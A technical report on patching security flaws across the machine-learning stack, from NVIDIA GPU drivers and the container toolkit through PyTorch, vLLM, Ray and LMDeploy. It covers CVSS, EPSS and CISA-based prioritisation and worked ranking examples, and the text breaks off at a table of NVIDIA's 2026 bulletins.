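# Patching the machine-learning stack: flaws in GPU drivers, frameworks and model-loading code

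## The layers beneath an AI model and how they pass on their flaws

The machine-learning stack is the software between a trained model and the hardware that runs it. A model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. To run the model, other programs must read the weights from a file, copy them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and do the arithmetic. Chip makers write some of these programs and open-source projects write others. An organisation that deploys a model usually wrote very little of this software but inherits its flaws. Patching means finding those flaws, deciding which to deal with first, installing corrected versions and checking that the fixes took effect.

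Patching most of the stack is like maintaining any server, but its two ends are unusual. At the bottom, ordinary programs send requests directly to a driver that has full rights over the machine. At the top, the software reads, and sometimes executes, files from people the operator doesn't know.

### From the chip to the model file

On NVIDIA's GPUs, the bottom layer is firmware for the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the card that starts and manages the chip. NVIDIA writes this firmware and ships it with the driver under the same version number (NVIDIA, *GSP Firmware*), so firmware fixes arrive as driver updates. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) class this processor as privileged hardware, along with the memory management unit that separates different programs' GPU memory. The firmware exchanges data with the kernel driver rather than with users' programs.

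A GPU's kernel driver runs inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full rights over the machine. The driver allocates GPU memory, passes commands to the chip and builds the page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to places in physical memory. Any program with access to the GPU, even one with no special rights, can send the driver requests, and a flaw in how the driver handles them is a flaw in code that runs with full rights. NVIDIA publishes an open and a proprietary version of its driver, and supports its Blackwell generation and later only on the open one.

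CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, is split between two packages, both written by NVIDIA and described in its *Why CUDA Compatibility*. The driver package contains the parts that run in the operating system's kernel and libcuda, the library programs use to reach them. The CUDA Toolkit contains the compiler, the runtime and the mathematical libraries. The libraries run with the privileges of whichever program loads them and work on that program's data, while code running on the GPU has the lowest privileges in the system.

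Operators usually run AI software in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs and isolate it from other programs on the machine. A vLLM container, for instance, holds the vLLM server, Python, PyTorch and the CUDA libraries, and an operator can start it on any host with a suitable driver. Packt's *Exploiting a system with an evil Docker container* explains that a virtual machine runs its own operating system, whereas a container uses the host's kernel. Virtual machines depend on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among them. NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager helps divide GPUs among virtual machines, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-24201* records a flaw in it that could expose or alter data.

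The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs through a small program called a hook. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the hook runs after a container is created but before it starts, reads the container's configuration file and makes the chosen GPUs available to the container. The hook normally runs on the host with root (full administrator) rights, and some of the settings it reads can come from an image that a stranger built.

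The framework, the library in which developers define, train and run models, sits above the container toolkit. Meta started PyTorch, the most widely used framework, and a large open-source community now develops it. PyTorch runs with the permissions of the user who launched it and handles model files, training data and messages from other machines.

Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, both open source, load a model and answer requests to it. They too run with the rights of the user who starts them, but they take input from anyone who can send a prompt. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that searches these two servers for failures by feeding them unusual inputs. The paper argues that such servers are a "first-order security surface" because they execute many users' requests at once and reuse stored state between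 requests.

The last layer is the model file, which anyone with an account on a public repository such as Hugging Face can publish. Loading a file in some formats, including Python's pickle, can call functions that run with the server's permissions.

### The vocabulary of flaws and fixes

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) essentially define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities an identifier, the CVE, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-22807 is a flaw in vLLM that let Python code in a downloaded model repository run on the server.

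vLLM's developers fixed this flaw in version 0.14.0, so operators can patch it by upgrading to that version or a later one.

CVSS scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and in version 3 a score of 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and anything above that as critical. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) lists this one at 8.8, along with the answers behind the number. An attacker can strike over a network, the attack is not complex, the attacker needs no prior rights, a user must do something (here, load the model), and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. Version 3.1 of the standard gives each answer a fixed weight:

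- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which the standard rounds up to 8.8. If the attack had needed no action by a user, the last weight would have been 0.85 instead of 0.62, and the score would have been 9.8. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how many machines run the software, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's vulnerability database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vendor withholds details of a flaw, the database assumes the worst, so a flaw with no published details scores 10.0.

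Remote code execution means attackers run commands of their choice on a machine they reach over a network or through a file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a case in vLLM, where anyone who sent a malicious message to a service for moving data between machines could take control of the server.

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine than one was given. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports a 2026 example, CVE-2026-24187, in which NVIDIA's display driver kept using memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills that memory before the driver uses it again can influence the driver, which has rights the attacker lacks.

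Serialization converts an object in a program's memory to bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the object from them. OWASP's *Deserialization of untrusted data* warns that malformed bytes can crash a program or make it execute code. PyTorch has a restricted loader for untrusted model files, but OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a crafted file could corrupt memory even when opened with that loader.

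### Four routes of inheritance

Software packages often contain copies of other people's software. Python packages that include compiled code are commonly distributed as ready-built archives called "wheels". A standard tool, auditwheel, copies the outside libraries a wheel needs into the archive so that it works on any Linux system. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, examined the top 100,000 Python packages and found that only 1,878 of them, about 2%, bundle outside libraries like this. Because other packages depend on them, directly or indirectly, they affect 28% of Python's public package index.

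In one case described by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the package igraph contains a copy of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, taken from an old Red Hat release and vulnerable to CVE-2025-6021. Another package, scppin, depends on igraph and can reach the faulty function through it. Someone who installs scppin on a fully updated Debian machine still has the flaw, because Debian's updates replace only Debian's copy of libxml2, not the one inside igraph. For just ten such CVEs, the researchers found 39 packages whose latest version bundled a vulnerable library, and 312 more whose code could reach one.

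Container images repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Developers build them on a base image, a ready-made set of operating-system files that often includes CUDA and PyTorch. Those files don't change until somebody rebuilds the image. The problem is worse when many projects rely on a small set of critical packages, as Tan and colleagues found in earlier work on TensorFlow and PyTorch cited in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025).

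Developers also copy source code by hand, and lists of dependencies don't record these copies. In the case known as ShadowMQ, Oligo Security found a vulnerable file in SGLang that began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". A search for the original flaw's CVE identifier may miss such a copy. The CVE Program's rules call for one shared identifier when products share the vulnerable code, but for separate identifiers when the organisation assigning them is unsure whether they do.

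Version pinning keeps old flaws in place after a fix exists. The driver, CUDA and framework versions have to match, so teams find a combination that works and keep it. Newer NVIDIA drivers run applications built with older CUDA toolkits without conditions, so in principle an operator can install a driver fix and leave everything above it alone, but the testing and downtime hold operators back. An older driver runs applications built with a newer toolkit only within limits or with an extra compatibility package. NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility* notes that data centers may qualify and schedule driver updates separately from application updates. The package lets them adopt new CUDA versions without changing the driver, which also removes one of the ordinary reasons for replacing an old driver.

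Software higher in the stack is tied more tightly to specific versions of other software. The developers of RAPIDS, a family of GPU data-science libraries, build and test each release against specific versions of CUDA and Python, according to RAPIDS's *Platform Support*. Installing a fix that comes only in a new release can therefore require other upgrades. Some software may not get a fix at all. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe, an older model server, warns that no further security patches are planned.

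The last way a layer can pass on flaws is through its design. Developers of distributed computing software have long assumed that every machine on the network is friendly, and PyTorch's developers built in this assumption for the sake of speed. PyTorch's *Security Policy* explains that its distributed features check no one's authorization, accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive. It also says that models are programs, so running an untrusted model is running untrusted code. The policy does not count any of this as a vulnerability in PyTorch.

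vLLM inherited the consequences. Its developers meant the data-moving service in the OSV advisory to be reachable only on a private network, at an address the operator chooses. PyTorch's default was to listen on every network interface regardless of that address. vLLM's *Security* now tells operators to close the gap with a firewall. The CVE Program's rules say that insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, which fits badly with PyTorch's position. In practice the same behaviour was a documented feature in one layer and a security advisory in the next, and an operator who followed only PyTorch's advisories could have missed it.

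Severity scores also depend on assumptions about the network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* covers a remote code execution flaw in vLLM's older engine. The developers decided not to fix it because the engine was already off by default and the repair was invasive. They advised users to keep the engine on a secure network. The flaw's score of 8.0 is based on an attacker who is on an adjacent network and already has some rights. If the attacker could be on any network and needed no rights, the score would be 9.8.

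### A downloaded model on a shared machine

Suppose several customers share a GPU machine, each using a separate container. One customer starts a container with vLLM 0.13.0 and gives vLLM the name of a Hugging Face model to load.

The earliest danger comes before vLLM starts, when the container toolkit's hook reads the configuration. If an attacker built the image and the hook mishandles one of the image's settings, the attacker's code can run on the host as root. The attacker then controls every container on the machine, including other customers' containers.

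Next, vLLM works out what kind of model it has to load. A Hugging Face repository can include Python files, and the `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to control whether they can run. In versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0, vLLM loaded some of these files without checking the setting, so the code ran even if the operator had set it to false, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* records. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) adds that this happens before the server handles any request and that the attacker needs no access to its interface. Whoever controls the repository gains the rights of the vLLM process, and with them access to the weights, users' future prompts, any passwords or keys stored in the container, and the GPU. A crafted weights file that exploits a flaw in PyTorch's loader could give an attacker the same access a moment later.

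A running server can be attacked through its network ports. If PyTorch's internal port is open to the network, an attacker who can reach it may be able to run code as the server's user without supplying a model. An attacker gains less from the public port. vLLM's API key protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`, so anyone who can reach the port can run the model without a key through `/invocations` or halt it through `/pause`, but neither gives control of the machine. A development mode, which operators should never enable in production, comes close to giving that control because it lets callers invoke arbitrary methods on the engine.

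An attacker inside the container may be able to escape through the GPU's kernel driver. The container needs access to that driver to use the GPU, so isolation cannot simply block this path. By exploiting a driver flaw like CVE-2026-24187, an intruder who began with a poisoned model could become root on the host and reach the other customers.

Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker can achieve the same privilege escalation without starting from a coding error in how the driver handles requests. They used Rowhammer, a technique that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells until the disturbance flips a bit in a neighbouring row. From an ordinary CUDA program, they flipped bits in the GPU's page tables and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. They then used the GPU to corrupt data that the driver keeps in the computer's main memory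 and uses without sufficient checks, which gave them a root shell. The attack worked even with the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, switched on.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on the RTX A6000 card, with error-correcting memory switched off. They found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with it off by default. That default is understandable, because error correction can reduce speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6%. When they reported the attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

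If the operator had given each customer a virtual machine instead of a container, an attacker who gained root through the kernel driver would control only one customer's virtual machine. To reach other customers, the attacker would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or in a component beside it such as the virtual GPU manager.

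## Listing what is installed and deciding what to patch first

An advisory for vLLM or an NVIDIA driver is useful only to an operator who knows which machines run the affected version. Keeping track of installed software is harder on AI systems than on most servers, because researchers install their own packages and container images come with hundreds of components. A thorough search also turns up more flaws than anyone can fix at once, so the operator needs a way to rank them.

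### Making the inventory

The standard form of inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable file that lists the name and version of each component in a piece of software. A scanner usually produces this file. It unpacks a container image and reads the records that package managers keep, such as Debian's status file of system packages and the folder of metadata beside each Python library. It then lists each component in a standard notation, so version 2.49.2 of Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, becomes `pkg:pypi/ray@2.49.2`.

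The scanner then looks up each component in advisory databases. GitHub keeps one for packages in the main programming languages. OSV, which Google started, combines GitHub's reviewed entries with those of Python's own advisory project and several Linux distributions. Each entry gives the range of affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) covers a flaw that let model files run code through PyTorch's restricted loader. It lists every version before the fix in 2.6.0 as affected, so a scanner that finds PyTorch 2.5.1 should report a match.

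The lookup can fail because databases name the same package differently. That OSV entry identifies PyTorch by its source repository. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), which reproduces data from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists it as a Linux Foundation product named `pytorch`. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* (2025) lists it as `torch`, the name developers use to install it. A tool that doesn't connect these names can miss the flaw or report it twice. False alarms are also common, because Linux distributions often fix flaws in an old version of a package without moving to the new version number.

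### What the inventory misses

A scanner that relies on package managers' records misses anything they omit, such as the old copy of libxml2 inside the igraph package and the code that SGLang's developers adapted from vLLM. To find bundled libraries, a scanner has to open each Python wheel and identify the compiled files inside. Since 2025 Python's packaging rules have let a wheel include an SBOM that lists these libraries, but older wheels have none. Finding copied source code requires a tool that compares the code itself.

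The GPU driver is installed on the host, outside every container image, so image scans cannot find it. Package advisories may not help either. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) showed no advisories for that driver flaw when NVIDIA published it in May 2026. The operator has to collect the driver version from every machine, for instance with the `nvidia-smi` command, and compare it with NVIDIA's list of fixed versions.

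In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator listed seven groups of servers running five different driver versions. According to the affected ranges in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), three groups already had the fix and three needed an update. The seventh ran version 575.57.08, which the ranges don't address because they cover only the 535, 580 and 595 branches. Since the flaw was in branches both older and newer than 575, it is safest to assume that 575 has it too and to move those servers to a branch with a fix.

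An SBOM built from package records also leaves out models that a server downloads when it starts. Operators can record each model's repository, exact revision, file format and cryptographic hash. The revision matters because the owner of a repository can replace the files under the same name. Advisory databases mostly cover software, so checking even a complete list of models against them usually won't reveal a malicious one.

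Some AI software never enters the inventory. Field Effect, a security company, warns that Ray is hard to find because people often install it as a Python package inside an AI project rather than as an enterprise application. It may be on developers' laptops as well as in containers and cloud clusters.

Finally, a flaw may not be in the databases yet. LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw that its developers described in their own repository on 18 April 2026. NVD received the CVE two days later, and GitHub's main advisory database published the entry on 21 April. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) notes that there is no easy way to search advisories that exist only in individual repositories. For those first two days, anyone watching the project could read the details, but a scanner would probably have missed the flaw.

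### ShadowRay, a flaw the vendor disputed

Scans can also miss a flaw that has a CVE and a critical score. Ray's Jobs API accepts programs and runs them on the cluster. It did not check who was sending them, so anyone who could reach the port of Ray's dashboard could run commands on the cluster. In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported this and four other flaws to Anyscale, which maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed the other four and disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022.

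Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called all five reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It argued that Ray exists to run code, and that Ray's documentation tells operators to keep clusters on a controlled network. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes Anyscale calling the lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision", though one the company meant to change in a future version. PyTorch's developers take much the same position on their distributed features.

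Oligo Security objected that people were not using Ray that way, and that Ray's instructions were partly to blame. The official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged users to open the dashboard on every network interface. Industry experts Oligo asked did not know the Jobs API existed. The guide is the weakest point in Anyscale's defence, since a vendor can't easily rely on network isolation while its instructions undermine it.

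The dispute also kept the flaw out of inventories. The CVE Program marks such records "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanners skip them. OSV had no entry for the flaw when Oligo checked. An operator could therefore have scanned every image without seeing a warning, although NVD scored the flaw at 9.8.

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The oldest trace was a reverse shell (a connection through which a hijacked machine takes commands from an attacker) opened on 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE appeared. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and stole password hashes. The clusters also exposed database passwords, private keys, access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack, and Hugging Face tokens that would let an attacker overwrite a company's published models.

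The evidence for the attacks is good, because Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs in which Oligo could read the attackers' commands. Oligo's estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is much less certain, because it includes machines that "might have been compromised". Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. Both accounts can be true, since many victims of cryptocurrency miners never notice them, and users of free software have no particular reason to report an attack to the company that develops it.

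Anyscale then released a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside, but it does not check what is running on them, according to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication but left it off by default. That insecure default received its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the issuing organisation rejected the identifier at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. The stated reasons were that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the identifier conflicted with the older CVE.

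The databases still cover this flaw only in part. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which marks the flaw as disputed. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) shows that GitHub's reviewers did not process their own entry until September 2025, and its range of affected versions stops at 2.49.2. NVD's data, in CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner using either set of versions would find no match for Ray 2.52.0, even on a cluster with authentication switched off and the dashboard open to the internet. An operator has to check the configuration and open ports to find that exposure.

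Attackers are still interested. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that more than 230,000 internet-exposed servers were involved in the scanning linked to ShadowRay. That figure counts the servers attackers could look for, only some of which were compromised.

### Five kinds of evidence for ranking

CVSS is the most widely available score, and many companies set deadlines by it, for example 14 days for anything critical.

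EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on past attacks produces new scores every day. According to GCVE, the PyTorch loader flaw had an EPSS score of 0.43% in June 2026, which was still higher than the scores of about 63% of all scored vulnerabilities. Most scores are very low because attackers never exploit most flaws.

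SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces a numeric score with a short series of questions. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes answers to three of them for individual CVEs. Its analysts label exploitation as none, proof of concept or active, and judge whether an attacker could automate every step and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. In CISA's original version, these answers and the importance of the affected system led to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

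CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have used. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the lack of one is little evidence of safety if few people monitor the affected software.

Only the operator can supply the remaining information, which is how exposed its own system is. A flaw that is urgent on a public server may be harmless on a machine that untrusted users can't reach.

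In June 2026 CISA combined several of these in a binding order to US civilian agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency asks whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether it gives total control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out the deadlines that follow:

- If the flaw is in KEV and gives total control, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Exposure and automation make no difference.
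- A flaw outside KEV can also get three days if the machine is exposed, the exploit is automatable and it gives total control.
- Other combinations get 14 or 60 days.
- A flaw that meets none of the four criteria can wait for the next system upgrade.

When CISA tried this at one large agency, only 1% of findings fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait. Carpenter (2026) notes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that CVSS plays no part in the decision. He welcomes the change but warns that SSVC labels have not covered every CVE and that few commercial scanners could use them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or attacks that begin before a flaw enters KEV. Agencies have until 7 December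 2026 to start meeting the deadlines.

### When the scores disagree

NVD scores the PyTorch loader flaw at 9.8 and GitHub scores it at 9.3. That difference is harmless, because GitHub used version 4.0 of CVSS and NVD used version 3.1. Fluid Attacks gives GitHub's version 4.0 answers but pairs them with version 3.1 answers that describe a different sort of flaw, one that is hard to exploit, exposes no data and allows only minor tampering. The version 3.1 formula turns those into:

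- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

The sum rounds up to 3.7, a low score for a flaw that the same page labels critical. A tool that imports only the version 3.1 answers would put the flaw near the bottom of the list. The low score is almost certainly an error, because the flaw lets an attacker run code.

Even careful scorers can treat similar flaws differently. NVD scored the PyTorch flaw 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker needs no help from a user, while the 8.8 for the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22807 is based on the attacker needing that help. Someone or something has to load a model in the PyTorch case too, and scoring that flaw on the same basis as vLLM's would also give 8.8. Both choices are defensible, since some services load uploaded models automatically, but the one-point gap reflects the scorers' assumptions rather than a difference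 in danger.

NVIDIA scores its driver flaw CVE-2026-24187 at 8.8, which is high, but Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates it low, along with the other 14 driver flaws on its page. The low rating is probably because the page gives "local access" as the route of attack, even though it also describes the flaw as letting an attacker run code and gain privileges. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) also calls the flaw low risk, citing an EPSS of 0.01%. According to the CISA labels reproduced in Arawa's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), the flaw has no known exploitation and attacks on it can't be automated, but it gives an attacker total control.

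In CVSS, "local" means that the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine. That is a real obstacle on an office computer, but every customer of a company that rents out GPUs meets the condition, as does anyone who has broken into an inference server or hidden code in a model file. CVSS lets operators adjust a rating to suit their own installation. If an operator rated NVIDIA's flaw as reachable over a network, because customers submit their programs over one, its score would rise from 8.8 to 9.9.

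CISA's question about public exposure has a similar gap. According to Tenable, a machine counts as exposed if someone outside the agency's network can reach it through a routable IP address. A GPU host with no public address would not count, even if it ran containers for fifty outside customers. An operator who uses CISA's method for a shared cluster should also check whether people it doesn't trust can run code there.

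The operator on NVIDIA's forum asked whether it had to patch a "local" flaw on a site with no outside connection. Isolation keeps out strangers on the internet, but an employee with an ordinary account could still exploit the flaw, as could malicious code inside a model that somebody carries in on a disk. The flaw would matter much less if everyone who could run programs on those servers were already an administrator and all the programs came from trusted sources.

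### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The LMDeploy flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something the attacker cannot reach directly. LMDeploy accepts the web address of an image for a model to process, but it did not check whether the address pointed inside the operator's network. An attacker could use this to request cloud credentials from an internal service that supplies them to the server.

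Sysdig, a security company, set up a decoy server running the vulnerable version and recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub's main database published the advisory. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying the cloud credential service and several ports that databases and administration tools commonly use. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the file, the function and the missing check, which was evidently enough information to build an attack.

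The Hacker News (2026) reported that this attack came within 13 hours of public disclosure, but it came about three and a half days after the advisory appeared in LMDeploy's own repository. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, described only one attacker on one decoy. It suggests that AI models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits, which is plausible, but it offers no direct evidence that this attacker used one. The case does show that obscurity gives little protection, since LMDeploy is far less popular than vLLM and someone still tried to exploit the flaw within days.

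The second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, took longer to be added to KEV. It let a malicious web page or advertisement send jobs to Ray through a developer's browser, if the developer was using Firefox or Safari. Ray tried to refuse requests from browsers, but it identified them by a label that a web page could change. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) dates the disclosure to 26 November 2025, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. Two days later, CISA noted that a proof of concept existed. It added the flaw to KEV on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after disclosure. Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the deadline for agencies as 20 August.

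Attackers may have started well before August. *CVE-2025-62593*, a page on the site Exploit Intelligence, cites a separate list of exploited flaws kept by the company VulnCheck. GajShield reports that the security company Bitsight saw a botnet called RondoDox try to use the flaw, but the botnet's exploit seemed to contain a mistake that would have made Ray reject its requests. Recorded attempts therefore don't prove that anyone got in, although CISA evidently had enough evidence to call the flaw exploited.

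The Ray flaw had a low EPSS score even though it was known to be exploited. stack.watch's *Ray RCE via Browser Before 2.52.0 (User-Agent Bypass)* (2025) shows a score of 0.37% beside the notice that the flaw is in KEV. That was slightly lower than the score for the PyTorch flaw, for which CISA had recorded no attacks. EPSS is a forecast, so once there is evidence of attacks, the operator should go by that instead.

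Most organisations patch far more slowly than either case allows. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, cited by Tenable, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. A public inference server therefore needs some protection before it is patched. For LMDeploy, Sysdig recommends limiting the addresses the server can contact and protecting cloud credentials with a session token, which this kind of forged request cannot obtain.

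### Ranking five findings on one cluster

A hypothetical company uses a GPU cluster to rent containers to outside customers, offer a public image-reading service through LMDeploy 0.12.2, and give its own researchers Ray 2.49.2. The Ray dashboard is reachable from the office network but not from the internet. The researchers' training image contains PyTorch 2.5.1, which they use only to load files they made themselves. The GPU drivers predate NVIDIA's May 2026 fix.

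Sorting by CVSS version 3.1 gives the order of the rows below, and the last column gives the order once exposure and exploitation count.

| Finding | CVSS | Who can reach it | Evidence of attacks | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | 9.8 | The research team | None recorded by CISA | 5 |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | 9.8 | Anyone on the office network | Attacks since 2023 | 3 |
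| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | 8.8 | Web pages that developers visit | In KEV | 2 |
| NVIDIA driver, CVE-2026-24187 | 8.8 | Every customer | None recorded by CISA | 4 |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 7.5 | Anyone on the internet | Attempt on a decoy within days | 1 |

LMDeploy moves from last to first because a stranger can attack it at any time without anyone's help, and may obtain credentials for the company's cloud account. The company should upgrade to version 0.12.3 the same day and replace any credentials that the server could have obtained. A US agency might have to start with Ray's browser flaw instead, because it is in KEV and gives an attacker total control. In practice, both jobs fit within three days.

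The company should handle the two Ray flaws together, because upgrading to version 2.52.0 fixes the browser flaw but leaves the Jobs API open to anyone on the office network until someone turns on token authentication. A scanner that relies on GitHub's version range would mark both as resolved after the upgrade. The company should also check Ray's job history for anything its researchers didn't submit. If the dashboard were open to the internet, the older Jobs API flaw would tie with LMDeploy for top priority.

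The driver comes fourth only because there is no sign of attacks yet. Any customer could try to use the flaw to reach other customers' data, so the update shouldn't wait for the next routine upgrade. Work on each machine has to stop during the update, but the company can update a few machines at a time over the following days, starting with those that several customers share.

The upgrade to PyTorch 2.6.0 or later can wait until the next rebuild of the training image, as long as the researchers load only their own files. It has to happen before any of them tries a model from Hugging Face.

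## Patching GPU drivers

NVIDIA published security fixes for its GPU driver at least four times in 2026. In December a South Korean cloud company disclosed a break-in that it traced to flaws in the driver.

### How a driver flaw becomes root access

On Linux, the driver appears to programs as a few device files, such as `/dev/nvidia0` for the first card. A program opens one of these files and sends numbered requests through the ioctl system call, each with a block of data attached. One request reserves memory on the card, another makes that memory visible to the program, and others set up a queue for work. The program can then put commands in the queue without going through the kernel each time. Developers who use PyTorch never see any of this because NVIDIA's libcuda library sends the requests.

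LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190* explains that even tasks with few privileges need direct access to the GPU to compute efficiently. Ordinary users can therefore open the device files, and the container toolkit adds them to any container that gets a GPU. NVIDIA intends its own libraries to make the requests to the driver. But Quarkslab, a French security company, showed that anyone can make them directly with the definitions that NVIDIA publishes alongside its open driver, so the driver has to handle requests that libcuda would never send.

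Quarkslab found two flaws in that handling, and NVIDIA fixed them in October 2025. During certain requests, the driver keeps a small record on the kernel stack, the scratch memory for the current call, and links the record into a shared tree. It removes the record from the tree when the request ends. The first flaw let a program make a request that crashed partway through, before the driver removed the record. The kernel then released the stack memory, but the tree still pointed to it.

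That leftover pointer was the second flaw, a use-after-free. Quarkslab got the kernel to reuse the freed memory for a buffer that an ordinary program could write to. The next time the driver went through the tree, it read a forged record and wrote to an address Quarkslab had chosen. Quarkslab used this to gain the ability to read and write kernel memory from an unprivileged process on a laptop.

An out-of-bounds write can give an attacker similar power. Suppose a program asks for 268,435,457 records of 16 bytes each, which need 4,294,967,312 bytes. If the driver calculates that size as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, the result wraps round to 16. The driver then reserves space for one record and writes the rest over adjacent kernel memory. CVE-2025-33219, a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux kernel module, is an integer overflow of this general kind. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU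 Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* gives its score as 7.8.

Once attackers can write to kernel memory, becoming root is fairly simple. The kernel keeps a record of each process's rights, including the user ID of the process's owner. An attacker who finds the record for their own process can change that ID to 0, which is root's ID.

NVIDIA fixed the use-after-free by adding a safer way to store the record, but Quarkslab found only one function that used it. Quarkslab warned that other functions might still have the same weakness, though it did not test them. Installing one fix doesn't rule out similar flaws elsewhere in the driver, which is a reason to plan for regular updates.

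### Why a virtual GPU flaw can reach the host

A company that rents out virtual machines can give one of them a whole GPU or divide a GPU among several. NVIDIA's software for dividing GPUs, vGPU, has two parts. A guest driver runs inside each virtual machine, where programs use it like an ordinary driver. The Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host alongside the hypervisor, takes requests from all the guests and controls each one's share of the GPU.

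Customers usually have root inside the virtual machines they rent, so they can replace the guest driver with their own software and send the manager anything they like. An attacker therefore doesn't first need to find a flaw in the guest driver. In CVE-2025-23284, for example, a malicious guest could cause a stack buffer overflow in the manager (GCVE, 2025). In such an overflow, a program copies in more data than fits in the space set aside for it. The excess can overwrite the address where the program will continue running, and a guest that controls that address may be able to run code on the host.

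NVIDIA fixed another flaw in the manager, CVE-2025-33220, in January 2026. According to eSecurity Planet, a malicious guest could have used it to escape its virtual machine and compromise the hypervisor. An attacker who controls the hypervisor controls every virtual machine on that host, including those without a GPU.

vGPU is also harder to patch because it has two parts. The provider can update the manager, but the customer is often responsible for the guest driver, and a fix may require updating both.

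### NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins

NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at once and patches each one separately. The first part of a driver's version number identifies its branch. The Linux versions below come from Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) for January, the security company ZeroPath for May, HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) for September, and Schock's *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (2026) for December.

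| Bulletin | Notable flaw | Score | Fixed Linux drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
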